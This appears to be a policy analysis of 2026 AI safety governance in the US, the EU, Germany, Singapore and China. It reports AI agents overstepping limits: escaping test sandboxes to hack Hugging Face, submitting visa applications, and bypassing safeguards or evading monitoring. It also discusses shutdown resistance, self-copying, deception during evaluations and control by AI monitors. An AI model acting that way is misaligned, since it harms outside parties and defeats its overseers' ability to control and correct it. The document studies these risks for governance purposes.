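In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed set of computers meant to keep them from affecting anyone outside. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. No criminal or hostile government was using the agents, so checking customers' identities or watching for misuse would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, but the harm was far smaller than anything officials call catastrophic.

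CyberScoop reported that the breach increased calls for stronger government action. By late September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and American officials had to explain why the government still relied on developers' voluntary co-operation.

### Nick Andersen and "the worst that can happen"

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington on 9 September, "We know the worst that can happen." He said that without serious changes "in quick succession", people in the audience would have to explain to their families and friends "why we didn't do enough".

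In context, Andersen was talking about a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, not an existential one, although his remark could easily be mistaken for a warning about human extinction. He had just been talking about decades of "really bad decisions" and "overwhelming" technical debt, which is the upgrading and repair that organisations have put off. He had also given almost the same warning in Baltimore in June, when "the worst" meant cyberattacks, physical damage and failing emergency communications. Smalley's report of the remark mentions rogue AI agents and a researcher who was leaving Anthropic over safety, but she added that background herself.

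Andersen thought AI made this danger more urgent. He told reporters that many infrastructure operators feared they were about to be "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities", because AI was finding flaws faster than they could fix them. He wanted more staff for CISA, which had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had promised in June to refill about 600 posts and said the agency had about half the people it needed. More staff would not restrain AI developers, and Andersen did not ask the developers for anything.

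Other officials and executives at the summit thought AI was getting too much attention, and said that simple attacks were still far more consequential than anything AI was doing (Geller (2026), *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). Andersen moved closer to this view in November, after a run of technology failures that included a nationwide halt to flights. He said that no cyberattack had caused the halt, and that the AI "vulnpocalypse" might have overshadowed the need to withstand every kind of failure (Starks (2026), *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better protected against both AI-powered attacks and faulty updates.

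### What Sean Cairncross wants

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross explained the administration's approach more fully. On 29 September he spoke to USTelecom, a telecommunications trade association, shortly before a White House lunch with the President and the heads of AI companies. Two days later he spoke at a *Washington Post* event. President Trump had already rejected binding regulation, so Cairncross was defending government policy, whatever he thought privately.

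He wanted infrastructure operators to use AI for defence, and said the government was working with them to get models deployed "as quickly as possible". He said the "Mythos moment" in the spring had "crystallized" this work. He also wanted incentives for operators to replace old, unsupported systems, a subject he called less "sexy". Richard Horne of the UK's NCSC would stress the same subject in November.

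Along with this advice, Cairncross warned that chief executives should know which agents are running on their systems and in their supply chains, and "what they are authorized to access" (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). Suppose a water utility hires a contractor whose agent schedules maintenance on the pumps. If the agent's login also lets it stop the pumps, one mistake could cut off a town's water. A chief executive who knows the agent has this access can have it removed.

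A utility that installs agents quickly, say five in a month, has less time to check what each can do. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, wrote in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (2026) that an agent with authority over power equipment could fail, exceed its instructions or fall under an attacker's influence, and that in an extreme case operators might be unable to restore power.

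Cairncross also supported testing, as long as the government did it with industry. He said companies were working with CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, to evaluate models, including their guardrails and the sandboxes that contain them. When asked about Hugging Face, he said the engineering work on the problem had since increased "by an order of magnitude". He gave no figures, and a tenfold increase in work on sandboxes would not necessarily make escapes ten times rarer.

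He objected to the government setting limits itself. He said that once it enters a field like this, it soon wants to "adjust the dials directly", and that such control is hard to reverse. He also thought this would "slow, at this point, the innovation cycle that is to our benefit". His third reason was staying ahead of China, though the three reasons support different conclusions.

### Would rules slow innovation?

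Whether regulation slows the pace of releases depends on the rule. Suppose a developer releases a model every 120 days, and a new law requires a 30-day government review before each release. If the engineers wait for the result before starting the next model, releases come every 150 days. If they work on the next model during the review, releases still come every 120 days, but each model arrives 30 days later.

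Even a single delay in approving a model that finds software flaws keeps it from a hospital's defenders while attackers may be using a similar one. Officials could reduce this harm by letting selected defenders use the model during the review. The June executive order already encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

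Accidents can slow innovation too. A bank may put off buying an AI agent after reading about agents breaking into other companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said at the White House, sitting beside Trump, that "safety is how trust is earned." Huang was there to support voluntary measures, but if he is right, a rule that prevents accidents could help the industry grow.

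Cairncross's first reason is therefore a good argument against slow or badly designed rules. It is much weaker against, for instance, a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, since a company can file a report without delaying a release. His words "at this point" also leave him room to change his mind.

### Does competition with China rule them out?

Cairncross said the United States had never faced a world in which its adversaries "have the frontier". He had good reason to worry, because Anthropic gave American companies a chance to repair their software before others had a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and a Chinese developer might not have. Cilluffo and Sellers, who favour binding rules, agreed that the country couldn't count on China for "predictable warnings, transparency or restraint".

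But Cairncross also called the American lead "significant", and a large lead leaves some room for caution. If the lead were 240 days, a review that delayed every release by the same 30 days would shorten it once, to 210 days. A review that stretched each release cycle from 120 days to 150 would shorten it by another 30 days with every release, eliminating it after eight releases. The design of the rule therefore matters even more when the lead is considered than it did for innovation alone.

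The example assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. Cairncross gave a reason to doubt this when he said that China's "fast follow" relies quite a bit on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a later American release would delay some of the copying.

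Cairncross wanted AI companies to protect their models from China. A law could require them to, and better protection would help preserve the American lead. His second reason therefore supports rules on security, even though it counts against rules that hold back releases.

Trump has also resisted calls to slow down, arguing that China would catch up. But his administration has talked to China about AI. In September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026)). Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that such talks could make it easier to keep AI under human control despite the competition. An agreement to slow down would go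 much further than an agreement to warn each other, and each government would have to be able to verify it.

### Are controls hard to reverse?

Recent experience suggests that the government can quickly drop a control that the President alone imposed. On the first day of his second term, Trump ended developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the administration's own export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline, and it lifted the controls within three weeks.

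Laws last longer than voluntary commitments. The 1954 licensing system for private nuclear reactors is still in force. Officials and companies build their work around a law, which gives some of them an interest in keeping it. Congress can guard against this by giving a law an expiry date. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats had one, and it lapsed in autumn 2025 when Congress missed the renewal deadline.

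Cairncross's third reason also leaves out the harms of not regulating that are hard to reverse. The government can repeal a bad licensing rule after two years, having caused two years' delay, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, or undo a biological attack that the model made possible. Someone who thinks such an attack very unlikely may still prefer to avoid the rule, but the comparison has to include the harm from having no rule as well as the harm from a bad one.

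The events of June also complicate Cairncross's position because the government had no law on frontier models and intervened anyway, with a tool designed for exports. Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) called for options between those two extremes. Without a law, the government has roughly those two choices. A law could add others, for example by letting officials order a fix within ten days before they resort to a ban.

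### The accord of 29 September

At the White House lunch on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", an agreement with the administration on a way for the industry to police itself. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the sixth company.

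*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company is to have technical safety controls, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members that reviews the results. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

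Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". That week, in a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but few list that one.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to the following dates, which come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

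| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

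A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards are "internal", so they may differ between companies. A company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would have to explain itself to the White House and the press, perhaps while five rivals announced that they had met theirs.

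As with the 2023 promises, the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that lied, for instance about having hired an auditor, but not against one that admitted missing the deadline. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force.

### Better checks than in 2023, but no promised law

The accord improves on the White House commitments of July 2023 in one respect, because auditors can inspect a company from the inside. Under the earlier commitments, outsiders mostly had to judge a company by what it chose to publish. An auditor could ask to see who has access to the model weights, then check whether former employees' accounts still work.

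How useful this is depends on the terms of the contract. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in September that METR investigated the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI invited it to. OpenAI decides which outsiders can examine its unreleased models. METR may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements cover other parts of its work (Johnson (2026), *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Cilluffo and Sellers want evaluators to have about as much access as employees and to be free to publish safety findings, but the accord's published deadlines require neither.

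AI auditing also lacks safeguards that financial auditing has. A listed company, like an AI company, chooses and pays its own auditor, but it must follow accounting standards that it did not write. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. An AI auditor may have to apply the company's own standard. If that standard requires engineers to review each sandbox once a year, the auditor can confirm that they did so, but AI agents may still escape a month later.

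Painter also told Congress that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise. An auditor would therefore have to go beyond reading the company's policy and test whether the monitoring AI notices bad behaviour, for instance by staging an escape.

The 2023 commitments were stronger in other ways. They listed specific dangers for companies to test for, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and signatories agreed to publish reports. Amazon and Microsoft signed them in July 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

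The two documents differ most on what should come next. The Biden administration called the companies' promises a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation replaced them. According to Basu, the accord makes only "a vague reference" to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he seemed to regard the matter as settled.

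The White House may not have decided whether the accord will replace a law or lead to one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that it was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. For now the accord serves as a substitute for a law, though it could become a step towards one. Even a clearly stated intention to make it binding would guarantee little, since no law followed the 2023 promises.

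### A task force without CISA

Trump announced the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor are vice chairs. None of them runs a cybersecurity agency. The force must report on AI risks and government oversight within 120 days, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

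Its first "action" followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. This was another case of a developer's own model acting on the outside world during a test.

Trump said the task force would "coordinate the federal government’s engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society. That overlaps with CISA's job, yet the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Stan's account of the December meeting with the companies names Clayton, the three vice chairs and Kratsios, but not Andersen or Cairncross.

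The omission could make the force's job harder. If Clayton's staff learn that a new model can disable a common type of pump controller, they will have to reach thousands of water utilities, many with only a handful of employees. CISA's regional staff know some of these employees, but an intelligence office does not usually deal with them.

The administration could point out that CISA still has a role in AI security. Cairncross said his office was running a pilot project on defence infrastructure with CISA and the Defense Department, and another on rural hospitals. CISA also had no confirmed director to send to the meetings. But an acting director can attend, and a utility still couldn't tell from this explanation whom to call.

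### Two letters from Cantwell and Rounds

On 13 October, two senior senators on technology and cybersecurity, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios asking for "a coordinated national response around standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". They wanted CAISSI to have the money and experts to keep up with frontier models, and federal laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They also wanted tests of whether models escape from sandboxes, and a role for universities and other independent testers.

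To support their request, the senators wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These included sandbox escapes, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring and "other unexpected actions", so the figure does not mean there were tens of thousands of breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Most of the incidents may have been minor, but it is worrying that so many needed examining after the event.

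Johnson described the letter as a call for new standards and regulations. In their press release, the senators ask for "standards and risk-management frameworks" from NIST. Companies are normally free to ignore these, so the administration could grant most of the requests and keep its voluntary approach. Even then, more independent testing would make it less dependent on what companies tell it.

Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on 17 November, this time mainly about defence. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they warned that American defences "are not keeping pace". Their examples included:

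- decades-old flaws that AI had found in PHP, software that millions of websites use;
- AI agents that had got into customers' accounts at large banks, which sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent them;
- a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a security test, although the senators accepted that this did not prove malice.

The senators observed that installing a patch across connected systems can take weeks or months, so finding flaws faster is not enough. They proposed a national competition to shorten the time between the discovery of a serious flaw and effective protection against it. That time is a sensible measure, because the number of flaws found rises even when nobody fixes them. They also asked the task force to bring in CISA to help banks, hospitals and utilities adopt defensive AI, and wanted NIST to write security standards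 for the defensive agents.

Before either letter arrived, Cairncross had said that co-ordination between government and industry was improving, which partly answered the letters. The December deadlines were also a partial answer, because the senators had asked for auditing. But the accord's auditors will work for the companies, and the senators had written that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy".

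### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to bind developers by law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

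| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others |

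The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model could have come too late. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed a badly sealed sandbox. Liability would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to seal it and Hugging Face a clearer way to recover its losses. The accord's internal teams and technical controls could also cover testing, if the companies choose to apply them there.

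Cilluffo and Sellers proposed something similar to the stricter bills. A developer whose model's abilities had outpaced its safeguards would have to make a credible case for safety before continuing high-risk work, and officials could order a temporary halt if the case failed. Under their proposal, uncertainty "cannot automatically count as permission". Under the accord, by contrast, a company can proceed unless it decides to stop.

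The administration has answered the bills largely with Cairncross's argument about the dials. House Speaker Mike Johnson also favours voluntary measures, which makes it harder for any of the bills to reach a vote. Cairncross's objection applies most to the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Trahan's bill would give officials fewer controls to adjust.

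Legislators also lacked a document that could have helped them, the framework for testing models that the administration had agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but would not publish. A coalition of organisations objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed full access to the framework while it was writing rules for frontier AI. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but it is harder to justify secrecy about the procedure, such as how long a review takes and what happens when a model fails. If the voluntary system works as well as Cairncross believes, publishing the procedure would give Congress a reason not to interfere with the system.

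Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months. If the President signed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Until then the country would still depend on voluntary commitments and whatever powers the administration already has. Jen Easterly proposed self-regulation for this kind of interim period in 2023, but she expected the government to be writing the rules in the meantime.

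## 2023 to 2026: officials in Europe and Asia

The bills before Congress would give the American government powers over AI developers that the European Union already has. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has bound companies, including American ones, that make the most capable general-purpose models and put them on the European market. European cybersecurity chiefs can therefore discuss whether the law is enough, rather than what companies should do until there is one.

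### A voluntary code for a legal duty

Article 55 of the act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test and secure these models, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can tell from the article that they must reduce the risk of a large cyberattack, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should delay a release.

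The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 that supplies the detail of the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was one of the independent experts who led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the act.

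Meta still has to obey Article 55, whereas a company that declined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 had no duty at all. The easiest way for a company to demonstrate compliance is to sign the European code and follow it. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has said that such companies can expect more requests for information.

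### Hacking and loss of control under the code

Signatories must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; "cyber offence"; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition includes temporary losses of control, so it covers small accidents as well as existential risk.

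Under the code, a developer preparing a new model first sorts each risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do. For hacking, the lowest tier might be a model that explains known attacks, the next a model that can take over a small, undefended test network, and the highest a model that can break into a hardened network. The developer decides which safeguards each tier requires, such as refusing to write exploits or checking customers' identities. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators, and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a margin for error.

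If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. It also sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code is therefore stronger than the White House commitments, which did not require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

Its main weakness is that the company defines the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer in a hurry could require strong safeguards only for models that can break into hardened networks, then release one that can take over the networks of most rural hospitals. The AI Office can object, but only if its staff understand the tests about as well as the company does.

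Loss of control is harder to test for because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The code requires developers to consider a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. For example, if an agent might treat its own shutdown as a fault to prevent, testers can order it to shut down 1,000 times in a simulation and see whether it ever copies itself elsewhere.

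If the model obeys every shutdown command in the simulation, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would resist less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in the same conditions. That still allows for up to 300 failures in 100,000 shutdowns. The estimate is also worthless if the model recognised the simulation and would behave differently outside it. Signatories have to guard against deception during tests, but no known test can rule it out.

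The code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

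A breach like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, seems to belong in the second row. OpenAI could dispute whether the duty applied if the model involved was not yet on the European market.

### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the AI Office can investigate a developer, require it to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market.

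A company with revenue of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. If it expected to gain €2 billion by releasing a model before its rivals, it might treat the fine as a business expense. A ban that lost it its European customers would be a stronger deterrent. If they supplied a fifth of its revenue, the ban would cost it €8 billion a year.

Members of the European Parliament doubted that this was enough when they discussed Claude Mythos on 6 May. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, feared large attacks on hospitals and banks and wanted "clear rules". José Cepeda, a Spanish socialist, objected that the act does not cover military systems. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, answered that the existing rules were "designed to be future-proof" and that the EU now had to apply them properly, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with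 AI models*. Two parliamentary groups regretted that Anthropic had refused to attend.

The Mythos case exposed a gap in the act that Spanou's answer did not resolve. The act applies when a developer puts a model on the European market, and Anthropic had not done so with Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore avoid some of the act's duties by holding a model back. This exemption makes sense if the model stays secure, but someone could still steal it, or the developer could lose control of it.

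European officials had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, an ENISA source said that nothing was confirmed, and the article noted that the Commission could demand access to models from August. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson announced that discussions with Anthropic had resulted in ENISA getting access to Mythos 5, a later version (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA already had access to two OpenAI models. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that the agency did not have access to the newest version, 5.1.

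The Commission's power to demand access may have helped in those talks, even though nobody announced its use. A company negotiates differently with an official who can compel it. But three months is a long time at the pace of improvement AISI had measured.

### ENISA's advice

ENISA has no power over AI developers, and most of its July paper on frontier AI is for the governments and infrastructure operators it advises. One company told the agency that its count of officially catalogued flaws had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. It then found about 500 a day using frontier AI tools.

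ENISA sees an "Authority Gap" between attackers and defenders. Many organisations have a committee that approves changes to important systems, but the committee cannot meet in the few minutes that an automated attack might leave. ENISA suggests that operators of essential services may have to let software install patches automatically, weighing the risk of a faulty update against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach".

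Suppose an automatic patch has a 1 in 100 chance of taking down a hospital's records for a day, which would cost €100,000, while a successful attack would cost €10 million. The expected cost of patching at once is €1,000, so waiting for approval is worse if the chance of a successful attack during the wait is above 1 in 10,000. A breach does not have to be nearly certain to justify patching at once, and for most organisations on most days it isn't. But if the faulty patch would hit a system that keeps patients alive and also cost €10 million, automatic patching makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack is at least 1 in 100.

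That second case worried Dave Chismon at Britain's NCSC, who wanted a person to be accountable for each risky action. ENISA has not fully settled the matter either, because the same paper recommends "human-gated triage", in which people check what the software proposes.

In the paper, ENISA lists "Technical Debt as an Existential Risk", meaning that old, unsupported systems endanger the organisations that depend on them. The phrase does not refer to human extinction, and ENISA adds that such systems can still be defended. ENISA does not discuss loss of control.

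ENISA asks more of AI developers than the Five Eyes leaders did in June. It wants them to train models with limits "stronger than a guardrail" and to ensure that the models suggest code that is secure by design. It also wants the EU to use the AI Act and two cybersecurity laws to get the risks from the most advanced models assessed and reduced. It suggests common European tests, including simulated networks and chained attacks. These would address the code's weakness, because a company could no longer choose the tests that suited it. But ENISA also writes that suitable safeguards for models with advanced hacking abilities still "need to be identified", even though the law requires developers to reduce the risk.

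The European Commission (2026) presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. The plan calls for safer models, stronger enforcement of existing rules and faster detection of flaws, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*. In November ENISA rated the threat to the EU in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and named advances in AI and geopolitical instability as causes (Kitson, *European cyber security watchdog*, 2026). The agency also said that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and leaving defenders less time before attackers exploit a flaw (Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026).

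### Juhan Lepassaar on AI escaping human control

At the United Nations in late September, company executives and researchers warned that people might lose control of AI, with grave danger to humanity. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that the warning did not accurately describe how AI agents work, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026).

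He explained that an agent is a program that uses a language model to plan, act and adjust repeatedly until it reaches a goal. People set the goal and the limits. Problems arise when they give the agent too much freedom, overlook what its tools can do or make mistakes in its design. In his view, agents are not conscious and do not act independently.

This explains the 2026 accidents quite well, because they began when people made mistakes setting up tests. Engineers can also act on it by removing access that an agent does not need.

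But Lepassaar's account is a weak argument against the warning at the United Nations. An agent does not have to be conscious to copy itself to rented computers. If engineers cannot stop it, they have lost control, whether or not they made the original mistake. His account also assumes that people can foresee what an agent will do with the freedom they give it, but the accidents happened at companies that know more about these models than almost anyone else.

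Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, made a similar diagnosis and found it alarming. In August it warned that an AI agent's persistent pursuit of its goal could become a security risk, according to a headline on Security-Insider's page *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*. For example, an agent that has to finish a report by noon may look for a way around a locked folder, even though nobody told it to break in and it has no harmful goal.

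### Claudia Plattner on companies' promises

Claudia Plattner, who has run the BSI since July 2023, criticised the leading AI companies on 22 October 2026 for being lax about cybersecurity and said their voluntary commitments were not enough. "Turbulent times lie ahead of us," she said (translated). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that she wanted technical regulation to specify who owns an AI system, what task it has and what it may do.

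Those three requirements fit agents particularly well. For example, an agent might log in to a bank and ask to move €5,000. If it carried a reliable record of its owner, task and powers, the bank could see that a customer had sent it to pay household bills and that it may spend no more than €500 at a time, so the bank would refuse the transfer. Such records would also help with the problem that Senators Cantwell and Rounds raised about agents at large American banks.

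A criminal's agent would have no such record or would carry a forged one, so the rule works only if banks reject agents that cannot prove who sent them. The rule would do little about a model that helps someone grow a virus, because a chatbot can give that advice without logging in to anything. Plattner's proposal addresses accountability for what agents do on networks, which is close to her agency's daily work.

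Jen Easterly was a private citizen when she concluded that self-policing was not enough, but Plattner was running a national agency when she said so. She risked less politically than an American director would have, because Germany, as a member of the EU, had already accepted binding rules for AI developers. More notably, she still found the companies lax after the act's rules had applied to them for over a year and been enforceable for nearly three months.

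Plattner had been more cautious in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The BSI had talked to Anthropic's developers but had not been able to test the model. Plattner took the company's claims very seriously and expected "upheavals" in how people deal with software flaws, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She added that this raised questions of "national and European security and sovereignty". If an American company decides who may use the best tool for finding flaws, a German power company depends on that decision for access.

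The German government sounded calmer than Plattner that October. ntv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026) described the government and TÜV, the technical inspection association, as spreading "constructive optimism" on 7 October. According to the article, the government warned of dangers, but there would be no AI apocalypse for now. This is consistent with Plattner's remarks about turbulent times, since none of her statements cited here concerned extinction.

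Her agency will help to enforce other parts of the AI Act. In March BSI (2026) told the German parliament that, under a bill then before it, the agency would alert market regulators when it suspected that a high-risk AI system was insecure. It would also work with the Federal Network Agency to write binding rules for technical tests. These duties concern systems for sensitive uses, such as running an electricity grid. The Commission remains responsible for supervising frontier models.

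In August 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and the BSI published joint principles for designing secure systems built on language models. The agencies advised against running such systems fully autonomously without human oversight. Their advice is not binding, but it is consistent with Plattner's demand to settle what an agent may do.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has more power over critical infrastructure than CISA does. Under a 2018 law, the country's Commissioner of Cybersecurity can issue binding codes and directions to the owners of essential computer systems. For AI, however, the agency has relied on voluntary guidance. Its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, published in October 2024, cover a system from planning to disposal, much as the British code of practice does. A year later, the agency released draft guidance on AI agents for consultation.

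A power station in Singapore could therefore receive a binding order about the computers that control its turbines, while the company that supplies its AI agent has to follow security guidance only if its contract with the power station requires it. The agency can still influence the supplier indirectly by telling the power station what it may connect to those computers.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

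China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written about loss of control over AI more directly than most Western cybersecurity agencies. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in September 2024, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. It also warned that people could misuse AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

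The committee published a second version in September 2025, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles and linked it to the survival of humanity. It recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions and be able to cut off a system in an emergency. These are sensible precautions, but cutting off a system works only while all its copies are on computers that the operator controls.

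Neither version is a law, so a company is not fined for ignoring the framework. The committee also did not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop. The framework shows that Chinese officials take the subject seriously enough to put it in an official document, but it is poor evidence of how Chinese developers behave.

Chinese technical documents can still gain force through other rules. Since August 2023, binding regulations have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. In February 2024, TC260 published requirements that companies use in these assessments. For example, a company must test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The document was formally only technical guidance, but companies that wanted approval had good reason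 to follow it.

The Chinese government could also use this assessment to address loss of control, by adding shutdown tests. The 2024 requirements concentrate on chatbot output, including political content that the government prohibits, so a model that would copy itself could still meet all of them. China has more practice than the United States at checking models before release, but its checks have mostly covered output rather than loss of control.

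The framework slightly weakens Sean Cairncross's argument from competition with China, because it gives negotiators common ground. Both governments can say they do not want AI to escape human control, but neither can tell from this shared fear whether the other is exercising restraint.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

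The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outsiders may test its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already accepted a stricter rule in the European code, which requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with only limited exceptions. The Paris promise on testing therefore adds little for models that they sell in the EU.

The promise to share alerts could be more useful. Under the European code, a developer reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which does not help a Canadian hospital that runs the same agent. If the developer also warned other governments and companies within a day, the hospital could disconnect the agent before it did damage. The call's value depends on practical arrangements such as a deadline, because without one a company could send its alert a month later and still say it had kept its promise.

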